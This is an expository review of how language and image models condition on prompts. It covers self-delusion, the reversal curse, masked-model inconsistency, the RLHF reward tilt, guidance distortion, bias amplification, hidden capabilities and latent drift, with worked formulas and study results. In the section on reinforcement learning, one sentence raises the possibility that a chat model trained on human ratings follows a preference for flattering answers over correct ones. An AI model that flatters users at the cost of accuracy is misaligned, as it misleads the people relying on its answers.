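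In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that the same confusion can arise when a model's own output becomes part of its input. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert without seeing what the expert knew. The model does very well as a predictor, because once the expert opens box 1, the prize is certain to be there.

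Now let the model choose. It has seen both boxes opened equally often, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If the program then treats this choice as though it had come from the expert, it will predict the prize with certainty:

P(prize | box 1) = 1

The choice was random, however, and carries no information about where the prize is. The correct calculation keeps the original odds for the two arrangements:

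P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. They imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers and then takes its own announcement as evidence about the menu.

The mistake matters only when something outside the text can prove the model wrong, such as someone opening a real box. If the model is writing a story about the expert, it can put the prize in any box and still be faithful to the recordings. The problem also goes away if the model has access to what the expert saw, or if its observations are detailed enough to reveal the arrangement.

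Getting the right answer requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear inside it, the certain prediction would be correct, and the recordings of the expert would look exactly the same. Ortega and colleagues stress that the probabilities alone don't show what causes what.

### Word order and conflicting answers

The events that a prompt describes needn't come before the events in the output. A news report often gives the result first and the causes later, and a model trained on news can do the same. But a model that writes from left to right can't easily fill in earlier text to fit later text, even if it plans ahead internally. In principle, it does assign a probability to every opening given an ending:

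P(opening | ending) = P(opening, ending) / Σ P(any opening, ending)

The sum has a term for every possible opening, which is far too many to add up. Users avoid this by stating the ending in the prompt, for example by asking for a story in which the butterfly dies. But this imposes a different condition, because the output now comes from texts that begin by giving away their ending. Such texts may not be much like stories that merely end that way.

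Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use a more direct method in *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*. They copy the known words to the front of the text, label each copy with its original position, and train the model to write the missing words from left to right. The copies are necessary because known words in their original positions take in information from the missing words before them, which would leak the answers. On passages with scattered known words, the method lowered Qwen3-14B's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) from 6.64 to 5.62. For a single gap in the middle, perplexity fell only from 6.36 to 6.26, and ordinary left-to-right prediction became slightly worse.

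Masked language models learn from the start to fill gaps using the text on both sides, but they have a different problem because their probability estimates can contradict each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates this with a two-word text in which each word is either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model estimates that the second word is "yes" with probability 0.9, and that the first is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the second is. The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.81. Suppose it also estimates that the first word is "yes" with probability 0.1, and that the second is "yes" with probability 0.1 if the first is. These estimates give "yes yes" a probability of 0.01, so no single distribution over texts can match all four.

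Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, use a counting argument to explain how this can happen. A distribution over the four possible texts has three free numbers, since the four probabilities must add up to one. A left-to-right model also supplies three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model supplies four, even if it fills only one gap at a time, and these need not be consistent with one another. The excess grows quickly with longer texts and larger vocabularies. In their tests on a large set of exam questions, two ways of masking the same question led the model UL2-20B to different answers 14% of the time on average.

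Newer models that can fill in words in any order also have this problem. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) used 1,000 passages to test how the probability of the same 128-token continuation changed when LLaDA-2.1-mini, a text diffusion model, revealed the words in different orders. In a consistent model, the probability would be the same in every order. The largest difference was 0.49 nats per token, a factor of about 1.6 per token and roughly 10²⁷ over the whole continuation. That comparison includes an artificial order that always revealed the least expected word first, so normal use would show a smaller difference. Still, anyone asking how likely such a model is to produce a given text needs to specify the order.

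Left-to-right models are immune to this, however they are trained, because their probabilities always describe one distribution over texts. But a consistent distribution over texts can still give an inconsistent picture of the world. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes the best-known example. Models that have learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often fail when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. It breaks no law of probability, because the two questions are different strings and only a fact about families connects their answers.

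The reversal curse is hard to reconcile with the camera view. If the model had one hidden state for the family, a prompt about the mother and a prompt about the son should both lead to it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which the failures came from the order of the words in training, not from any trouble with inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed them. These results count against the defence that the model represents the family but not how mothers relate to sons. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing the training data. The curse therefore isn't inevitable, but someone who has seen a model answer a question in one direction can't assume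 that it would answer the reverse.

### After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

So far we have treated the prompt as the start of a document that somebody might have written. Given only the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a model that has had only its first training might continue with more quiz questions, because such questions occur in quizzes. Developers of chat models then train them further. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for outputs that people or programs score highly. A chat model answers "Canberra", continuing a conversation between a user and an assistant, a situation that the developers largely invented.

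Hubinger and colleagues think the camera view can cover this, though they are unsure that it's the best description, especially after reinforcement learning from human ratings. One form of that training penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If P₀ is the original distribution, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

P(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

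This looks like an ordinary update on evidence, in which outputs with a high reward become more likely. For example, take the model that is right 84% of the time after a formal prompt and 36% after an informal one. If the reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20, the figures become 99% and 92%, and the gap shrinks from 48 points to 7. The gap shrinks because the reward outweighs what the style of the prompt suggested about the writer, not because the model has learned anything new about authors or the world. This may partly explain why recent chat models seem steady under rewording. If so, their steadiness is no evidence for Jose's claim about scale.

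Real training may not reach the ideal result, especially on prompts unlike those used in training. Sadrieh reviews evidence that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to phrasing largely intact. Also, if the reward can be anything, almost any change in behaviour fits the formula as an update of the original distribution, as long as the new model produces nothing that the old one gave zero probability. Saying that a chat model still "conditions" on its prompt therefore predicts very little unless we specify what the training rewarded and how that carries over to new prompts. For example, if people preferred both correct answers and flattering ones, their ratings alone may not show which preference the model will follow when the two conflict.

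Many chat models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues think the camera view applies more simply here. But to trust the reasoning, we then need to know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting at each step, because a careful argument and a plausible but bad one can start with the same sentence.

Further training could make a model's predictions more reliable in one respect than the camera view suggests. Suppose the program in the box example opens real boxes and learns from what it finds. It gets the prize about half the time, so the best prediction after its own choice is that the prize has probability ½. It could not have learned this from the recordings of the expert, who never opened the wrong box.

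## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where learned correlations are distorted

Suppose an image generator had learned exactly which pictures go with which captions, and sampled its outputs at random from what it had learned. Given the prompt "a butterfly", it would include flowers as often as the training pictures with that caption do. Real systems depart from this ideal at several points between the prompt and the finished picture, so a correlation in the training data can become stronger or weaker in the outputs, or override what the user asked for.

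### Captions leave out the obvious

Even the ideal generator would look biased if someone compared its output for the prompt "a butterfly" with all the training pictures of butterflies, rather than with those whose captions mention only a butterfly. Caption writers often mention what is unusual and leave out what any viewer would assume. A caption that mentions only a butterfly is therefore some evidence that the butterfly is somewhere ordinary, and we should expect more flowers in those pictures than in butterfly pictures as a whole.

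Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this effect for gender and occupation. In the data used to train Stable Diffusion, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that gave the person's gender, but only 30% of the pictures of male mechanics did. Suppose that one mechanic picture in ten shows a woman. Among the pictures whose captions don't mention gender, the share of women is then

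P(woman | gender not mentioned) = (0.1 · 0.32) / (0.1 · 0.32 + 0.9 · 0.70) ≈ 0.05

A model that had learned this perfectly would draw a woman for "a photo of a mechanic" about 5% of the time. An auditor who knew only the overall figure of 10% would conclude that the model had halved the share of women.

To find out how much of the apparent bias arises this way, Seshadri and colleagues chose 62 occupations and wrote four prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They generated 500 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had software classify the perceived gender of each person. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, their measure is

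amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The measure is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. The researchers then varied which training pictures they compared with the generated ones.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
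| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification because more than half of the captions state the gender, and the model followed such captions about 98% of the time. When the researchers used only captions without gender as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. So most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing prompts with captions that described a different sort of picture. For example, training captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or a sports body, while the prompt mostly produced heads of state.

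The 4.35 points that remain for ordinary short prompts could come from subtler differences in wording or from the model itself. The measurement also relied on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts, to classify gender. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so the two may share biases that could distort the measurement. Seshadri and colleagues also show that a small change in wording can reverse which gender appears most often. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. We therefore can't say whether a claim about what the model draws for attorneys is true without knowing the rest of the prompt.

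### The prompt that reaches the image model

In current products, the image model may never receive the words the user typed. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt when it uses the image tool, and developers can read the revised version in the response. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar step, in which a language model adds detail to the prompt. This rewriting is on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3, and Google warns that turning it off may make the picture match the prompt less closely.

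If r stands for a possible rewritten prompt, the system as a whole produces picture y from the user's prompt x with probability

P(y|x) = Σᵣ P(r|x) · P(y|r)

The left side is the prompt-level conditional, but the first factor on the right describes a language model, which has its own learned correlations. If the language model expands "a butterfly" into "a butterfly on a purple coneflower at dawn", nearly every picture will have a flower, even if the image model would have drawn one only half the time from the original prompt. For the hive prompt, the language model might add "deep inside the dark hive, with no flowers", which could hide a weakness in the image model.

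Testers who want to study the image model itself therefore need to see the rewritten prompt or bypass the rewriter. Google Cloud returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, but developers can turn the rewriter off. OpenAI also lets developers call its image models, gpt-image-2.5-sunburst and gpt-image-2.5-flare, without going through a general-purpose model.

Same-seed comparisons also become harder to interpret. Changing one word of the prompt may cause the rewriter to change twenty. If the rewriter samples its words, fixing the image model's seed isn't enough to repeat the run.

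### When one word absorbs another

The text encoder uses self-attention, which updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by how well the tokens match. In CLIP's encoder, this information comes only from the token itself and earlier tokens, so word order matters.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues found in *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) that distorted correlations can make objects disappear. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 ordinary prompts that named two closely associated things. "Rusty tracks with an old train" produced tracks but no train, while "an old train with rusty tracks" produced both. The prompt "an old train" also produced a train.

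In the failed prompt, "train" comes after "tracks", so "tracks" can influence its vector. The weight from "train" to "tracks" was 0.061, slightly more than the 0.055 from "train" to itself. In the successful prompt, "tracks" comes second, and its weight to "train" was only 0.044, against 0.077 to itself. The researchers then examined the cross-attention maps, which link each word to regions of the picture. The regions for the two words gradually separated in the successful run but stayed almost identical in the failed one. Tong and colleagues infer that the vector for "train" had become so similar to the one for "tracks" that the program drew tracks for both.

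Here, a strong association between two words produced a picture in which the two things did not appear together. This is strange if we expect pictures to follow the correlations in the data, because trains nearly always come with tracks, and a caption that mentions both leaves little doubt about what the picture contains.

Attention weights from one pair of prompts can't establish the cause, but the researchers also retrained the self-attention in the encoder's last layer so that the word for the missing object drew less on the word that dominated it. They kept the other attention weights close to their old values. The missing objects then appeared, and the layout of the pictures stayed much the same.

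The improvement was much larger in human ratings than in an automatic score of how well the pictures matched the prompts. On 30 prompts with 50 pictures each, the automatic score rose only from 75.7 to 76.4, with a standard deviation of over 2. Human ratings rose from 1.86 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, but these covered pictures from only six prompts. The full method also changed guidance, by using the retrained encoder for the prediction with the prompt and the original encoder for the prediction without it. With the retrained encoder alone, some objects came back and others were malformed. Attention between words is therefore probably part of the cause, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the whole cause.

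### Familiar and reversed arrangements

Stable Diffusion could draw an astronaut riding a horse but had trouble with a horse riding an astronaut. The natural explanation is that the model had been trained on many pictures of the first arrangement and drew it regardless of word order. Lovering and Pavlick tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023).

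The researchers ran a grammar parser over about 1.3 billion training captions and found a subject, verb and object in a tenth of them. From these they built 769 prompts describing scenes that an artist could draw, such as "A photograph of a dog chasing a ball" and the same prompt with the dog and ball swapped. They generated one picture per prompt, had five people rate how well it matched the prompt, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the estimated change in rating when ten times as many training captions contain an arrangement, with the other counts held constant.

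| Prompts | Ten times more captions with the requested arrangement | Ten times more captions with the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse absent from the captions | +0.31 | |
| Requested arrangement absent | | −0.06 |
| Both present, request more common | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both present, request less common | +0.14 | −0.11 |

Familiar arrangements clearly came out better. In the first group, 18 of the 26 prompts whose arrangement appeared more than 100 times succeeded. Lovering and Pavlick found no strong evidence that the prompt for a horse riding an astronaut fails because the reverse arrangement, an astronaut riding a horse, is common. That prompt belongs in the second or fourth row, where the effect of the reverse arrangement was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large effect of −0.40 is for prompts that ask for the more common arrangement.

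The usual role of each word seems to matter more. When the captions did not contain the requested arrangement, ratings fell by 0.19 for every tenfold increase in how often the subject had appeared as the object of some other verb. The model has trouble drawing a ball chasing a dog partly because balls in captions are usually the object of a verb and rarely the subject, whether or not a dog is involved.

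Rare and common arrangements also failed differently. In five of six sampled failures with rare arrangements, the picture contained only the subject or only the object. In six sampled failures with common arrangements, the subject was always there and the object usually was, but the action was mostly wrong and tended to resemble a more common one. These samples are tiny, and some arrangements that appeared ten times or fewer came out well. The study is also observational, and arrangements that people photograph often may be easier to draw for other reasons. The study gives some reason to expect trouble with a rare arrangement, but not enough to predict what a particular prompt will produce.

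### Guidance

Guidance changes how strongly the prompt affects the picture, and it can distort a correlation even if the network has learned it perfectly.

The technique uses scores. Here, a score is the gradient of log density, the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise its log probability fastest. (It has nothing to do with the scores that a language model gives to tokens.) At each denoising step, the predicted noise gives the score, apart from a change of sign and scale. Write s(x) for the score of picture x without a prompt and s(x|c) for its score with prompt c. The guided score is

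s(x) + w[s(x|c) − s(x)]

With w = 0 the program ignores the prompt, and with w = 1 it uses the learned distribution for the prompt. Larger values extrapolate beyond that distribution. One network can supply both scores because developers sometimes replace the caption with an empty one during training. Tong and colleagues used the equivalent of w = 8.5 in this formula.

Adding scores corresponds to multiplying densities, so the guided score is the score of a tilted distribution:

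p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)ʷ · p(x)¹⁻ʷ

Take a feature that occurs in 80% of pictures for a prompt and 50% of all pictures, and suppose that pictures differ in no other way that matters. At w = 3, the weights are

with the feature: 0.8³ · 0.5⁻² = 2.048

without the feature: 0.2³ · 0.5⁻² = 0.032

The tilted distribution gives the feature a probability of 2.048/2.080, or 98.5%, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 64:1. A model that learned the correct figure of 80% would then leave the feature out of only one or two pictures in a hundred.

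Guidance amplifies features that are more common with the prompt than without it, so a common feature does not necessarily become more common. Some invented figures illustrate this.

| Feature | In pictures for the prompt | In all pictures | Tilted, w = 2 | Tilted, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature in the example above | 80% | 50% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Daylight, if equally common everywhere | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
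| Colour, for a prompt about a grandfather | 80% | 95% | 45.7% | 15.1% |
| A flower, for the hive prompt | 20% | 2% | 75.4% | 97.4% |

Most of the grandfather pictures in the data are in colour, but black and white is four times as common among them as in other pictures, so guidance makes most of the generated ones black and white. In the last row, only a fifth of the hive pictures in the data contain a flower, perhaps because some are garden photographs. Guidance puts a flower in nearly all the generated hive pictures, because flowers are much rarer in other pictures in the data.

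The tilted distribution is also proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)ʷ, where p(c|x) is the probability of the caption given the picture. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) therefore interprets w as an inverse temperature on that probability. A high w acts like a low temperature and concentrates the generator on pictures from which the caption would be easiest to guess, which for "mechanic" presumably means pictures with overalls and a spanner.

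### What guided sampling produces instead

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that real systems don't sample from the tilted distribution, so we can't use that distribution to calculate the distortion. The generator works with noisy pictures until the last step, and it combines the two scores separately at each noise level. Adding noise to two distributions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise. Following the guided scores therefore doesn't produce samples from the tilted distribution.

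Bradley and Nakkiran work out a case in which a "picture" is a single number. Over all captions the numbers follow a bell curve with variance 2, and for the chosen caption they follow one with variance 1. All the scores are exact, so none of the discrepancy comes from poor learning. The variance of the output at guidance strength w is then

tilted distribution: 2/(w + 1)

sampler that adds fresh noise at each step: (2 − 2²⁻²ʷ)/(2w − 1)

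deterministic sampler: 2¹⁻ʷ

| | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1 | 0.50 | 0.235 |
| Fresh noise at each step | 1 | 0.39 | 0.143 |
| Deterministic | 1 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

Without guidance, the two samplers' output distributions match each other and the data. At w = 7.5, both samplers produce less varied outputs than the tilted distribution would, and the deterministic sampler's outputs have almost no variety. Two systems with the same weights, prompts and guidance strength can therefore have different distributions of outputs for the same prompt if they use different sampling methods.

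In a second example, the numbers form two well-separated clusters, one for each caption. Tilting should change almost nothing, since a number near either cluster already identifies its caption. But the guided samples ended up off centre, and with the deterministic sampler their distribution was also lopsided. The clusters overlap at high noise levels, and guidance alters the path there. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a similar effect for an older form of guidance that uses a separate classifier. Strong guidance bent the denoising paths away from the region where the classifier was uncertain.

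For the sampler with fresh noise, Bradley and Nakkiran show that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided step is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the prompt followed by a small correction towards a version of the noisy distribution tilted with exponent 2w − 1, which is 5 when w = 3. The program makes only one correction before it moves on, so it never fully reaches the distribution it is moving towards. The analysis doesn't cover the deterministic sampler, which is more widely used, though Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers appear to behave similarly in practice. They leave open whether a usable formula for the output distribution exists. The 98.5% in our example therefore indicates the direction of the effect, but the real figure could be higher or lower.

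Setting w to 1 turns guidance off, but the learned correlation is still hard to read from the pictures because unguided pictures are often incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt, even from large models. One reason may be that the network's scores are least accurate for unusual pictures, which guidance steers the program away from. If so, guidance corrects some of the network's errors while exaggerating correlations, and turning it off brings those errors back.

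### What disappears from the finished pictures

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the combined effect of all these steps. They gave the captions of 10,000 training pictures to four older generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. To compare the real pictures with the generated ones, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each picture with a few "concepts" from a learned vocabulary of 32,000. Each concept received a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means it was equally strong in both sets. They counted concepts below 0.1 as suppressed and those above 0.9 as exaggerated.

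All four generators strongly suppressed some concepts and strongly exaggerated others, but strong suppression was more common. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. The generators tended to do worst on rare concepts. The values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion were strongly correlated (0.82), but those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated much less with those for the other two generators (0.41 and 0.46). We therefore can't assume that unrelated generators leave out the same things.

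The prompts were the pictures' own captions, so a difference between prompts and captions can't explain these results. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification of gender imbalance under the same condition. The two findings are compatible because a generator can reproduce a common feature at about the right rate and still lose many rare ones. Nearly every picture of a person gives some evidence about gender, but very few pictures contain a bird feeder.

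The method can detect only what the autoencoder and the vision model beneath it represent, and it doesn't show which step removed the bird feeders. A close match can also be misleading, because some of the generated pictures closest to the originals seemed to be copies of layouts that the generator had memorised.

Bohacek and colleagues also compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The one with further training on people's preferences between pictures stayed closer to the concepts in the real pictures. So further training doesn't always move a model away from its data, although this is a single comparison.

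### Exaggeration, suppression and replacement

Guidance is the clearest source of exaggeration, because it can make a feature that the network learned to include 80% of the time appear in nearly every picture, even if the network has made no error. It can also suppress a feature, such as the colour in the grandfather pictures. A prompt rewriter exaggerates a correlation when it adds a subject's usual surroundings to the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues traced a gender imbalance to captions. In that case the model was close to the right distribution for the words it received, so the imbalance was mostly not exaggeration.

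The missing train and the bird feeders are both cases of suppression. The model had a relevant association and the prompt called for both things, but they appeared together in the pictures less often than expected from the data.

In replacement, the correlation overrides an explicit request. Two examples seem to be the common action that appears where the prompt asked for a rarer one, and the butterfly that appears on a flower where the prompt asked for a hive. When the flower replaces the hive during denoising is a separate question. An unusual prompt can also fail without replacement. Many of the failed pictures in Lovering and Pavlick's results were just missing something and did not show the familiar scene.

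These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their failure rates are out of date. The newest image generator mentioned so far with evidence of replacement is FLUX.1 [dev], which Huberman and colleagues tested on the hive prompt in 2025. None of the four studies covers Imagen 4 or gpt-image-2.5, and a success by either product would be ambiguous. If it correctly drew a horse riding an astronaut, the image model might have improved, or the rewriter might have added wording that made clear who was on whose back. Similarly, a rewriter could fix the train prompt just by mentioning the train first.

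A tester can count outputs reliably and still not know how strong a correlation the model learned. In the table of tilted probabilities, a feature that should appear in 80% of pictures for its prompt appears in 98.5%, and one that should appear in 20% appears in 97.4%. To tell these cases apart, a tester who saw either feature in nearly every picture would also need to know how common the feature is elsewhere and how the system samples.

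## Correlations a model has learned but prompts do not elicit

If an image generator keeps drawing butterflies on flowers when users ask for hives, it may never have learned to separate butterflies from flowers, or the prompt may fail to bring that ability out. Researchers can't tell which from the failed pictures, so they have to look for the ability with something other than an ordinary prompt.

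### Abilities that appear before prompts can use them

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on simple pictures of coloured shapes. The training set in the main experiment contained 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles. The model received numbers for colour and size instead of a written prompt. To draw a small blue circle, it had to combine a colour and a size that had never appeared together in training.

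The researchers tracked this in what they call a concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept. At intervals during training, they asked the model for small blue circles and used classifiers to measure how often the colour was right and how often the size was right. Each pair of measurements is a point on the graph, and the points form a path as training goes on. The path depends on how much the pixels change when a concept changes, which Park and colleagues call the concept signal:

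σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of concept values and G is the process that turns that list into a picture. The model learned colour sooner when the red and blue contrasted more, and size sooner when the sizes differed more.

Early in training, the request for small blue circles produced pictures that leaned towards a familiar kind, either small red circles if size had the stronger signal or large blue ones if colour did. The training path then turned sharply towards the requested combination, although ordinary prompts kept producing wrong pictures for some time.

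Park and colleagues suspected that the model had the ability from the turn onwards. To check, they tried two interventions on saved copies of the model from different points in training. One added a component representing "blue" to the model's internal activity. The other changed only the input by exaggerating the colour, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue. In all five training runs, both methods produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Guidance also helped only after the turn.

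The timing suggests that the interventions did not create the ability they were supposed to reveal, because the same interventions failed on earlier copies and two quite different ones began to work at about the same step. The researchers also took the component that processes the prompt from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. If the fully trained model responded to ordinary prompts, so did the altered copies from about the step at which the interventions began to work. The later part of training therefore seems mainly to connect the prompt to an ability that the model already has.

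Incomplete captions can weaken this connection. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from some of the prompts for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the training set lacked. When they left every "red" in, the model drew a blue triangle. As they removed the word from more prompts, the triangle turned purple, and when they removed it from all of them, the triangle came out red. With the word removed from half the prompts, exaggerating the colour gave correct pictures after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Captions for pictures of strawberries rarely mention that they are red, and Park and colleagues show a leading generator of the time drawing a red strawberry when prompted for a "yellow strawberry".

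Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, a model that had seen no women in hats still drew women without hats when prompted for women in hats, but intervening on its internal activity could produce the hats. A model trained on gender and smiling did learn to draw the missing combination from ordinary prompts. All these experiments involve a few separate attributes. A butterfly inside a hive involves a relation between two things, which they acknowledge their setup doesn't cover.

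### Recognising a relation and drawing it

A diffusion model can also choose between captions for an existing picture. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced this method, the Diffusion Classifier, in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023). The program adds known noise to the picture and has the network predict that noise once with each candidate caption. For each caption c it computes

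error(c) = average over noise levels t of wₜ · ‖noise − predicted noise given c‖²

and picks the caption with the lowest error. The weights wₜ say how much each noise level counts, and the original method treats all levels equally. The error is related to a bound on the log probability of the picture given the caption. If all the captions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule then favours the one under which the picture is most probable.

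The method needs no new training and can detect very small effects. For example, if a picture of a butterfly in a hive gives an error of 0.1520 with the hive caption and 0.1523 with the flower caption, the classifier selects the hive caption. But a difference that small might not be enough to make a hive appear in a picture generated from pure noise.

In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) compared recognising and drawing in the same three models. To test drawing, they prompted the models for scenes such as a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, and counted a picture as correct only if three people all approved it.

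| Correct drawings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 271 of 320 | 271 of 320 | 314 of 320 |
| Two objects | 105 of 396 | 129 of 396 | 306 of 396 |
| Two objects in a stated position | 6 of 400 | 19 of 400 | 113 of 400 |

Each prompt placed one object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. A generator that drew both objects as often as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did, but arranged them at random in one of these four ways, would get about 19% right. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium got 28%. For version 1.5, the same calculation gives 7%, but that model got 1.5%, so its images give no sign that it used the stated position.

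Jeong and colleagues then had each model choose the right caption for its own pictures. Models that generated pictures more accurately also chose captions more accurately, with a correlation of 0.77. The classifiers did worse when the researchers included the failed pictures, which suggests that they weren't just detecting the original prompt. That was a possibility because a model makes a picture by following its own noise predictions for the prompt, so the prompt might fit the picture well even if the picture shows something else. For positions, however, version 1.5 had only six correct pictures to classify, too few to tell us much.

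Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was by far the best at drawing but worse than the two earlier versions at recognising pictures from other sources, averaging 39% across ten existing benchmarks against their 43%. It did beat them, and CLIP, on spatial relations. But on pictures made by the earlier versions, its accuracy on colour and spatial tasks fell by 33 to 40 percentage points.

Part of the problem was how the classifier combined the noise levels. When there is little noise, the caption hardly affects the prediction, and when there is a lot, the prediction depends mostly on the caption and very little on the picture. Jeong and colleagues adjusted the weights wₜ using 5% of the labelled pictures from each benchmark. Accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 63% to 98% on a test of which object has which attribute, and from 30% to 42% on a spatial test. A few weights can't store the answers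 for individual pictures, so the extra accuracy came from differences already in the network's predictions, and the original 63% had badly understated what the model could distinguish.

*The Generative AI Paradox* argues that a model can generate things it does not understand. According to Jeong and colleagues, its image experiments used some models, such as Midjourney, to draw and others, such as CLIP, to recognise. This comparison can show that image generators as a group are ahead of image classifiers, but not that any single network draws what it fails to recognise. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is better evidence for the paradox because it drew better than its predecessors but recognised less well, although some of that gap closed when the researchers changed the weights.

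The same method could be tried on FLUX and the hive prompt by collecting existing pictures of butterflies in hives and on flowers, then comparing the errors under the two captions. If the hive caption gave the lower error on the hive pictures, an inability to tell the scenes apart would not explain why FLUX fails to draw butterflies in hives. None of these studies includes that test.

### Hidden quantities that drift

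A model can also produce convincing samples in the wrong proportions. Suppose developers train a model on recordings of robots crossing a maze, chosen so that every path length in some range is equally common. The recordings show the paths but don't list their lengths. The model could generate realistic paths and still produce some lengths more often than others.

*When does Observational Data Teach Latent Dynamics?* reports that such hidden quantities consistently drift in patterned ways, and calls this control misalignment. Its real-world examples are movement speed in planned paths, energy in a simulated double pendulum and speaking rate in synthetic speech. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same three settings, calls the phenomenon physical misgeneralization, and adds three mathematical tasks in which a formula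 with one hidden number generates each sequence.

For the table below, they trained diffusion models on data in which every value of the hidden quantity was about equally common. They measured drift as total variation, the share of samples that would have to change value to restore the intended mix. The last two columns describe the models' samples.

| Task and hidden quantity | Drift in the training data | Drift in three training runs | Direction |
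|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave: period | 0.004 | 0.026–0.044 | little change |
| Tent map: slope | 0.004 | 0.186–0.204 | too many middling values, too few high ones |
| Logistic map: growth rate | 0.004 | 0.097–0.155 | too many fairly high values, too few of the highest |
| Double pendulum: energy | 0.04 | 0.136–0.164 | higher |
| Maze: path length | 0.04 | 0.361–0.431 | longer |

In the maze, well over a third of the paths would need a different length. The effect also occurs in models other than diffusion models. On the tent map, the drift was 0.368 for an autoregressive Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and 0.950 for a variational autoencoder. The effect was much smaller in speech. Across 777 sentences, the Tacotron 2 system spoke about 3% faster than the recordings it had learned from, at 4.356 syllables per second compared with 4.222.

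Nishi and colleagues explain the drift by small errors that don't cancel out. Small wobbles in an efficient path nearly always make it longer and hardly ever shorter. Take a quantity with only two values, low and high, that are equally common in the data. If errors turn 20% of the low cases into high ones and 5% of the high cases into low ones, the share of high cases becomes

½ + ½ · (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.575

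To test this, the researchers imitated the errors by replacing short pieces of each training sequence with similar pieces from other sequences and adding some noise. They then measured the hidden quantity again. For the maze, the predicted mix differed from the model's by 0.113 to 0.179, much less than the drift. They had set the size of the errors using the trained model, so they didn't make this prediction entirely in advance. A version that used no information from the trained model was less accurate but came within 0.05 of the model on the three mathematical tasks.

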